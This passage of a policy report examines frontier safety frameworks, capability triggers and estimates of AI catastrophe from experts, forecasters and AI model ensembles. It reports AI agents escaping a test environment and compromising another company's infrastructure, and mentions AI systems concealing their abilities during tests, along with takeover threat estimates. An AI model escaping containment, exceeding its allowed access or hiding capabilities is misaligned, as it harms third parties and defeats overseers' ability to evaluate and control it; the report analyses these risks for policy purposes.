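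Much therefore depends on what companies put in their own frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. The median framework scored 18 percent overall, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent. The study covers written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that was scored.

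One criterion was whether a company states its tolerance for risk as a severity combined with a probability, which is what the running rule does with *H* and *p\**. No company did. The highest score was 10 percent, which Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Magic received for partial steps, such as putting numbers on what counts as severe harm. Several frameworks do describe the harm they aim to prevent:

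| Company | Harm | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None stated |
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | None stated |
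| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | None stated |

Google DeepMind also declines to set any criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, because it considers its thresholds in that area exploratory.

Capability thresholds are often vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantifying them, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. OpenAI has one of the few thresholds an outsider could check. It applies when, for several months, AI speeds up research so much that a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI says it would halt further development at that level until it had adequate safeguards. The same condition could also trigger a shift of research toward safety, but a company that waited for a fivefold speedup would start its extra safety work very late.

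No company gave a convincing argument that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk at a tolerable level. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50 percent on that criterion. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to judge their safeguards by what competitors do, so their standards could fall if a rival's did. Most developers have therefore adopted capability thresholds without saying how much risk those thresholds are supposed to allow. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It will be hard to show, for example, that a company has broken a promise to prevent "meaningful uplift."

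### What prompted Anthropic's measures in autumn 2026

Anthropic moved some of its researchers toward safety in autumn 2026, so we can look at what prompted a real shift. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities and named two things that had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving AI agents. In July, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

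Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave a timeframe and a size for the harm, but said only that it "could" happen.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment from teams that push the frontier, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It would also extend the six-week delay to its next pretraining run if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said Anthropic delayed the run because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).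 He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

These reasons don't include a probability of catastrophe, though Anthropic's leaders may have had one in mind. This is some evidence for the middle position, since the company moved a substantial number of people because of things it could observe. But Anthropic had not named those things in advance, so if the summer's research had gone a little more slowly, or the agents had done a little less damage, nobody could have held the company to moving anyone.

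The third measure, the 14-day wait before a new model may help with AI research, is much closer to a trigger. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which is fairly easy to observe, and the response is fixed. But it lacks a limit on risk from which the 14 days could be derived. Amodei suggests that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The shorter period reflects pressure on Anthropic to satisfy investors and keep pace with its competitors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

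The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the 14-day wait. If there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point when Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the waits add up to 84 days. He thinks six may well be an overestimate, and he wants Anthropic to stop altogether. Lifland estimates that even the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Amodei could reply that 14 days is an experiment and that Anthropic may lengthen it. But Anthropic has never said how much risk should remain after the wait, so neither side can show that a given number of days is enough.

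Anthropic's proposals for government powers have the same gap. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block the deployment of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and Amodei's November essay extends this to training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk". Lifland supports the power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgment calls, given the state of risk assessment.

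A developer could use incidents like July's as a trigger, promising to raise its safety share whenever its agents attack systems outside their task. This rule would need no forecast, and outsiders could tell whether its condition had been met, provided the company reported its incidents. OpenAI reported the July incident publicly and to European regulators. But the rule would give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents or to classify them as something else. It would also not help with a danger that no smaller incident preceded.

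### The estimate behind the condition

A condition that stands in for risk is useful only if the developer knows how it relates to the risk, and working that out requires the kind of estimate the developer hoped to avoid. In the invented example, the company set its trigger at an *m* of 10 percent because it believed there was a 50 percent chance per year that a serious attacker would try. If that guess is ten times too high and the right figure is 5 percent, the yearly risk is only a hundredth of *m*. It could then never exceed the limit of 1 percent, and the company would need no trigger at all. Even a precise test of the model can't reveal this error, because it measures only *m*.

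The link can also go out of date. Suppose society's defenses weaken and fail 40 percent of the time instead of 20. The trigger should then fire at an *m* of 5 percent. A company still waiting for 10 percent would allow a yearly risk of 2 percent, twice its limit. A panel that made a new estimate every quarter might notice the change, but a capability test would not detect it. Ten of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 10 percent or less on monitoring such outside changes.

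Koessler and colleagues say that as long as risk estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should not determine capability thresholds or deployment decisions. Expert judgment and general principles of safe design should count too. A company might even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brought large benefits. This is sensible advice when estimates are poor, but it means that the risk threshold no longer guarantees anything. With estimates of today's quality, the middle position amounts to a capability threshold set largely by judgment, with a risk estimate as one input.

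Triggering on a capability threshold still has advantages over triggering on the probability directly. The developer makes the difficult estimate once, perhaps a year before a launch, when less money depends on the answer and critics have time to examine each step. After that, the trigger depends on whether a model passed a test, which an outside auditor can check. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds drew more agreement than any other, with a score of 1.56. Koessler and colleagues think a company would still have a reason to skew the estimates behind its capability thresholds, but a weaker one, because the effect on any particular decision is less obvious.

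An observable condition shifts some of the pressure from the estimators to the test. A developer can try less hard to bring out its model's full abilities, and Stelling and colleagues also mention the danger that an AI system might conceal what it can do. Such a condition is therefore a good answer to people who distrust the estimators, as long as someone other than the developer runs the tests. It is a much weaker answer to people who think even honest estimators can't place the probability within a factor of ten.

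A developer that accepts that second criticism can still set the condition cautiously. If the chance of an attempted attack might be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, it can assume 50 percent and accept that the trigger will probably fire too early. A false alarm does less harm if it causes a reversible shift of research than if it causes a halt. But the upper end of the range is also an estimate, and some people put it very high. A developer that used the most pessimistic plausible figure at every step might find that its current models already meet the condition, and the trigger would then be permanently on.

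## The case against using these probabilities in decisions

Using the cautious end of a range of estimates makes sense only if the range contains some information about the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that it does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Most of their argument applies equally to the million deaths in the running rule, because AI has never caused a disaster on that scale either.

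### Past cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by citing past cases, citing a theory, or asking the skeptic to trust her judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices might change the answer by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster most needs to know whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether people would lose control of it, and that none of these classes helps with either question.

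For asteroids, theory makes up for the lack of data on large past impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI progress depends on inventions and political decisions, which follow no such laws. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI needs about as many computations as a human brain, but this assumption has much less support than those about asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate whether people could control such an AI.

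The remaining basis for these estimates is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in a months-long forecasting tournament on existential risk in 2022, and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, participants suggested that AI might persuade people to give it control of critical systems, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe. Even with a good model, forecasters would have to guess the chance that the model is wrong, because they can't calculate it from the model itself.

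Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that having a reference class is a matter of degree. They also don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability, a practice Scott Alexander defends in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Forecasters have had some success with unusual events. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent, and by February 11, thirteen days before the invasion, they had raised it to 70 percent. But invasions have many precedents, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters could predict an AI catastrophe as well.

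The Ukraine forecast suggests a different kind of trigger, since changes in an estimate may be more informative than its level. If a panel always overstates the risk tenfold, the risk has still doubled when its estimate doubles. A developer could promise to shift research whenever the panel's median estimate doubles within a year, but this rule would miss a risk that was high from the start.

A probability based on judgment can also come with reasons, which let a skeptic see which guesses to dispute. One reader of AI as Normal Technology put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent by multiplying five guesses: 95 percent that anyone builds human-level AI, 65 percent that powerful AI agents arrive before alignment becomes trivially easy, 20 percent that alignment then fails, 50 percent that the agents are able to take over, and 15 percent that no well-behaved AI stops them. Another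 reader disputed the steps one by one, arguing for example that alignment will never be trivially easy. Accepting that objection by replacing the 65 percent with 100 raises the result only to 1.4 percent, but replacing the 20 percent with 80 raises it to nearly 4 percent.

### Why the guesses vary so much

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, argues that even plentiful data may not make such estimates reliable. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are rarer. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the estimate extends it by another factor of ten million. If the trend line curved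 slightly downward, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave a median probability of 2 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in a "1-in-X" chance, after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 700, whatever the true probability is. Specialists may be less suggestible than the public, but anyone who writes the question for a panel could still influence whether a trigger fires.

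People may also give high estimates out of modesty. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years because a lower figure would sound overconfident, though the best scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent. People also copy each other, so if a prominent thinker says 5 percent, that figure can become the moderate position in a community. titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform.

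Some estimates can be wrong by a much larger factor in one direction than in the other. If a panel reports 20 percent, the true probability can be at most five times higher, but it could be thousands of times lower. A trigger set at 20 percent is therefore more exposed to false alarms than to gross underestimates. An estimate of 0.1 percent could be far too high or far too low.

One reader of AI as Normal Technology considered the approach useless because it lacks a clear baseline. Asteroid forecasters can imagine that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can say what AI without safety work would look like. The running rule largely avoids this problem because it uses an estimate of the risk at a safety share of 6 percent instead of zero, though people can still disagree about which projects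 count toward the 6 percent.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government may lack the right to act on an estimate even if it is accurate. Suppose the panel's 20 percent is right, but the panel can't give reasons that a skeptic would have to accept. A regulator who then made developers cut their capabilities compute by a quarter would be restricting their freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not do this, especially when the burden is heavy and falls unevenly. Forecasters could answer doubts about accuracy with a better track record, but to answer this objection they would need reasons that outsiders can examine.

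A capability threshold is a somewhat more legitimate trigger than a probability estimate because skeptics can check a test result. But officials would still have to rely on some of the same contested judgments to explain why the capability is dangerous.

The legitimacy argument is weaker for AI catastrophe than for most regulation, because the people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk. They could reasonably reject a developer's confidence that the risk is small, just as a developer can reject the panel's alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is sensible for a product that mainly endangers its users but much less sensible when millions of other people could die. Democracies also let officials act on other contested forecasts, as when a central bank raises interest rates because it expects inflation. The running rule would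 have some legitimacy, even among people who disliked the estimate, if a legislature had debated and passed it.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims also go further than their argument allows. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that someone who thinks the risk is unknowable can't be confident of either claim. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), gives reasons. For example, if governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, many applications will share the same weaknesses, and a single leaked model could defeat the policy. Both mechanisms are plausible, but weighing them against the danger of uncontrolled AI takes the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust in forecasters.

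### Unstated probabilities

Another reader of AI as Normal Technology argued that any choice of priorities reflects a decision about likelihood, even if the person choosing insists that the likelihood is uncertain. For example, a regulator might accept that a $10 billion shift would cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, but still do nothing. By the earlier formula, that regulator is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1 percent.

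The critics can answer that the regulator shouldn't accept those figures. The Knight Institute essay holds that the consequences of AI policies are as uncertain as the probabilities, and that even whether a policy helps or harms is uncertain. A regulator might reject the shift because she doubts that the research would work, so her inaction doesn't reveal a particular probability of catastrophe. But she still needs at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is to decide whether it deserves attention at all. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for AI policies that suit a broad range of scenarios, starts by assuming a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did.

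People also disagree about whether numbers communicate risk better than words. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. A reader replied that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2 percent to one in a million, and that people should prepare for a 2 percent risk but can perhaps ignore a one-in-a-million risk. Khan's remark is good evidence that a number alone doesn't settle how worried to be, though stating the number did reveal the disagreement.

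### When numbers replace the conversation

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure sounds scientific and so lends authority to a wild claim. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes a different objection that would hold even if the figure were right. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, they would not have foreseen laptops and game consoles.

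Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of these estimates is a good way to start conversations about regulating AI and preventing the harms people can foresee. A trigger is better because it ties the estimate to an action. But a developer can't tell from a panel's estimate of 20 percent whether the danger comes mainly from misaligned agents or from terrorists with a capable chatbot, and the two call for different research. A developer that moved a quarter of its capabilities compute to safety without knowing this could easily use it on the wrong problem.

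### Policies that help under any estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The Knight Institute essay lists several, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory reports of AI incidents and more funding for research on AI risks. Their 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds, among other examples, security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, which helps whether or not a would-be attacker used AI. On The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly favors preparation over prediction.

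Research on AI risks is on the list, so a moderate increase in the safety share might not need a trigger. Raising it from 6 to 10 percent would cut capabilities compute by only about 4 percent. For a company with Anthropic's spending and the division of compute in Larsen and Dean's example, the increase would cost about $1.1 billion a year. If a year of this research cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percent of its level, it would be worth the money at any probability of catastrophe above about 1 percent. The research would bring some benefit even if there were no risk of catastrophe, because customers want AI that does what they ask. Some people would put the probability below that threshold, but the loss would be small if they are right. A company could reasonably make the increase now, without waiting for a panel.

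The same can't be said for a rise to 30 percent. Cutting capabilities compute by a quarter would be an expensive mistake if the risk were negligible, so a developer needs some evidence of danger first. Narayanan and Kapoor's test also leaves out the possibility that the risk is high. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked whether policies should also be helpful in that case, when four extra percentage points of safety research might be far too little.

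A regulator would also struggle to enforce the small increase, because audits are too imprecise to catch a company that stays at 6 percent. Public grants would avoid this problem and most of the objection about legitimacy, since the Knight Institute essay distinguishes funding defenses against AI risks from restricting freedom by requiring licenses to develop AI.

A mandatory safety share is harder to justify than a grant but easier to justify than a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government measure more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A mandatory share clearly responds to future harm. Whether it restricts the people directly responsible depends on the danger, because a developer is much more directly responsible for an AI system that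 escapes its control than for a terrorist's misuse of one. A legislature could pass the measure in the normal way.

The critics might also want to spend the money elsewhere. The Knight Institute essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks a lower priority. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk favors more research. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. If research can settle whether misalignment is a real danger, even a small probability is enough reason to fund that research.

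*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls for a broad portfolio of defenses against AI risks, of which alignment is only one part. Kapoor and colleagues want society's ability to withstand harm to become central, and a developer's safety share leaves out most of that work. But they take seriously the possibility that AI may automate AI research, and they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, which they hope will provide early warnings. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A developer could promise to raise its safety share when agents start to pass such tests, which would bring the critics close to the position that triggers should depend on something measurable.

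### A company's own research budget

The legitimacy argument applies to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they question the use of forecasts only in public policy, and that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers." A company that voluntarily adopts the running rule spends its own money and does not force anyone else to slow down. It has to persuade its board and investors, not every reasonable citizen, and companies routinely make billion-dollar bets on forecasts that outsiders consider foolish.

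The objection about accuracy still applies to a company as much as to a parliament. If the panel's figure mostly reflects how the question was worded, the company will move its researchers at the wrong times. But it can reverse a mistaken shift at the next quarterly review without anyone's permission.

Government can also enforce a company's promise without endorsing or defending the estimate behind it. California can fine a developer for violating its own safety framework. If a developer wrote the rule used as this report's running example into that framework, the state would have to show only that the panel had reported a probability above 20 percent and that the safety share had not risen.

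## Estimates from experts, forecasters and AI models

Anyone setting up a panel to run the trigger can start from existing estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. These range from 1 in 10,000 for the next 12 months to near certainty with no date given. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions, but some of it is real disagreement.

### Public figures

The best-known figures are personal guesses that people give in interviews or researchers post online. Such a figure is informally called a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent but says that anyone who gives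 such a number is guessing. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. A developer shouldn't compare a figure meant that way with a limit.

These numbers also change as people repeat them. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was for "the next decade". Shendruk quotes his post correctly but describes the danger as one "by 2030". She may have confused his post with the one he was answering, in which a departing colleague wrote of "the end of the decade". For a 10 percent risk spread evenly over the period, changing the deadline from ten years to the end of 2030 raises the annual risk from about 1 percent to more than 2 percent. Hubinger also called the risk from existing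 models low, according to GDN Online.

Asked for his p(doom), Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. The article explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but the words quoted from Amodei don't mention extinction or a date. A permanent dictatorship built on AI would presumably also count as things going very badly, even if it killed few people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites his figure as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In an earlier interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei had put the risk that this "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". It is unclear whether he became more worried or had a different outcome in mind.

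Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, which a listener could take to mean 5 percent or 50 percent. About a week later he gave a number in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), saying that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that he was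 speaking as a private citizen.

A risk of 10 percent in each of three years would give a total risk of 27 percent, above the running rule's limit of 20 percent, provided that a takeover would kill at least a million people. Christiano's higher figure is better suited to a trigger because it doesn't depend on developers slowing down.

### Surveys

A mass survey asks many people the same question once, without discussion. The research group AI Impacts ran the most cited one in 2023, before AI agents did much AI research. It asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial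 intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

In a Delphi study, specialists answer in several rounds and see how the group answered before they revise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 categories of risk. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any category that Scribner lists. They judged 18 of the 24 categories more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

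These experts had a broad definition of catastrophe that included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech puts a total surveillance state in the same top category as a threat to humanity's existence. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarized the result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. This summary leaves out catastrophes that qualify only because of financial losses.

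### A tournament and a standing panel

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to improve forecasts through debate. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy on short-term questions. Hadshar describes four stages of forecasting and debate, held from June to October, with incentives for participants to predict accurately and explain their reasoning persuasively. On the question of extinction, the incentives for accuracy could work only indirectly, because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting it correctly.

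The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, answering the same question, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to reduce the difference.

The institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) present it as a way to get precise forecasts that can be proved wrong. Their co-author Arvind Narayanan opposes basing policy on extinction probabilities, but he can support the panel without contradiction because many of its questions concern events that forecasters can check within a few years.

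Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the panel for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

These answers don't assume that present plans continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. They may well be right, but under the running rule the panel is supposed to leave such reactions out, so these figures are probably too low to use directly in that rule.

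### Ensembles of AI models

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and allows only one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The institute reports the median of the four forecasts and repeats the exercise every week.

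On September 10, the models forecast the probability that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The medians were 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

AI models can answer far more questions than a human panel, and the best of them now approach superforecasters' accuracy on short-term questions. But the ensemble always consists of the models that currently lead the index, so its estimate can jump when a new model replaces an old one, even if the risk has not changed. A developer who used the estimate as a trigger would have to run the old and new models side by side for a while to tell whether a jump came from the new model or from a change in the risk.

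Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. Kauk put the exact question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers, without web access. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which may include published polls of experts. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models mostly repeat what people have written, their answers add little to what existing surveys already show.

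However, the answers varied with the model. The typical model's estimate was 7 percent at the lowest prices and about 13 percent at the highest, and expensive models tend to be more capable. The higher estimates could result from greater capability or from differences in how developers train the models. Chance also affected the answers. Stable differences between models and their settings explained only a little over half of the variation between single answers, but 85 percent of the variation after Kauk averaged five runs. Chance could therefore easily set off a trigger that relied on one run of one model.

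### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also includes forecasts of how the risk would change if AI progressed faster than expected. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. In September, the median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the probability of catastrophe again, assuming a top score that it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent.

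A developer could use such a forecast to set a capability threshold. Suppose it tolerated a risk of at most 0.5 percent by 2030. The ordinary forecast would be just under that limit and the fast-progress forecast over it, so the developer could look for the score in between at which the models' estimate reaches 0.5 percent. But a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of capability. A surprisingly high score might also be a sign that companies were racing harder, which could add to the risk in other ways.

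The human panel compared more extreme scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one. The estimates were 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and 2 and 10 percent by 2100. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found a similar increase for a narrower danger. The median expert in biology or biosecurity gave a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

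### Different questions and different opinions

| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | Closer to 10% than 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
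| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Delphi experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage | 2030 | 21.5% (highest listed category) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| AIRO, 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 6% |

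The definition of the event can matter more than the choice of forecasters. The expert panel gave a 2 percent chance of the larger harm by 2050 and a 62 percent chance of the smaller one, defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Definitions also explain most of the gap between the Delphi experts' 21.5 percent by 2030 and the panel's 0.3 percent. The panel thought that if the smaller event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts' definition also included $100 billion in losses, so the two groups may not disagree much about disasters of that size.

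The same figure gives an idea of how the panel would answer the running rule's question. A million deaths would count as an event with at least 50, so the panel's estimate for the next three years should not exceed 15 percent. The trigger would not fire unless removing the expected protective rules from the forecast raised the estimate a lot.

Some gaps between estimates remain after any adjustment. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is the event the panel considered. Hubinger must therefore give that event a probability of over 10 percent, at least five times the median expert's.

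Christiano's estimate is harder to compare, because a takeover might kill few people or kill them later. His 10 percent for the coming year and AIRO's 0.47 percent for 2030 are consistent only if at most about one takeover in twenty would kill a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Christiano has written that most people "could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence, so he probably thinks the danger is greater than the models' estimates imply.

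Part of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. If the median expert became certain of the rapid scenario, her estimate for 2050 would rise from 2 to 5 percent without any change in her view of how dangerous such AI would be. That would still be at most half of Hubinger's estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people with opposing views to study their disagreement. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an extreme collapse, such as a world population below a million for at least a million years. The groups' estimates that more than 60 percent of people would die within a five-year period before 2100 were 32 and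 1 percent. With this looser definition, the gap between the groups fell from more than a hundredfold to about thirtyfold.

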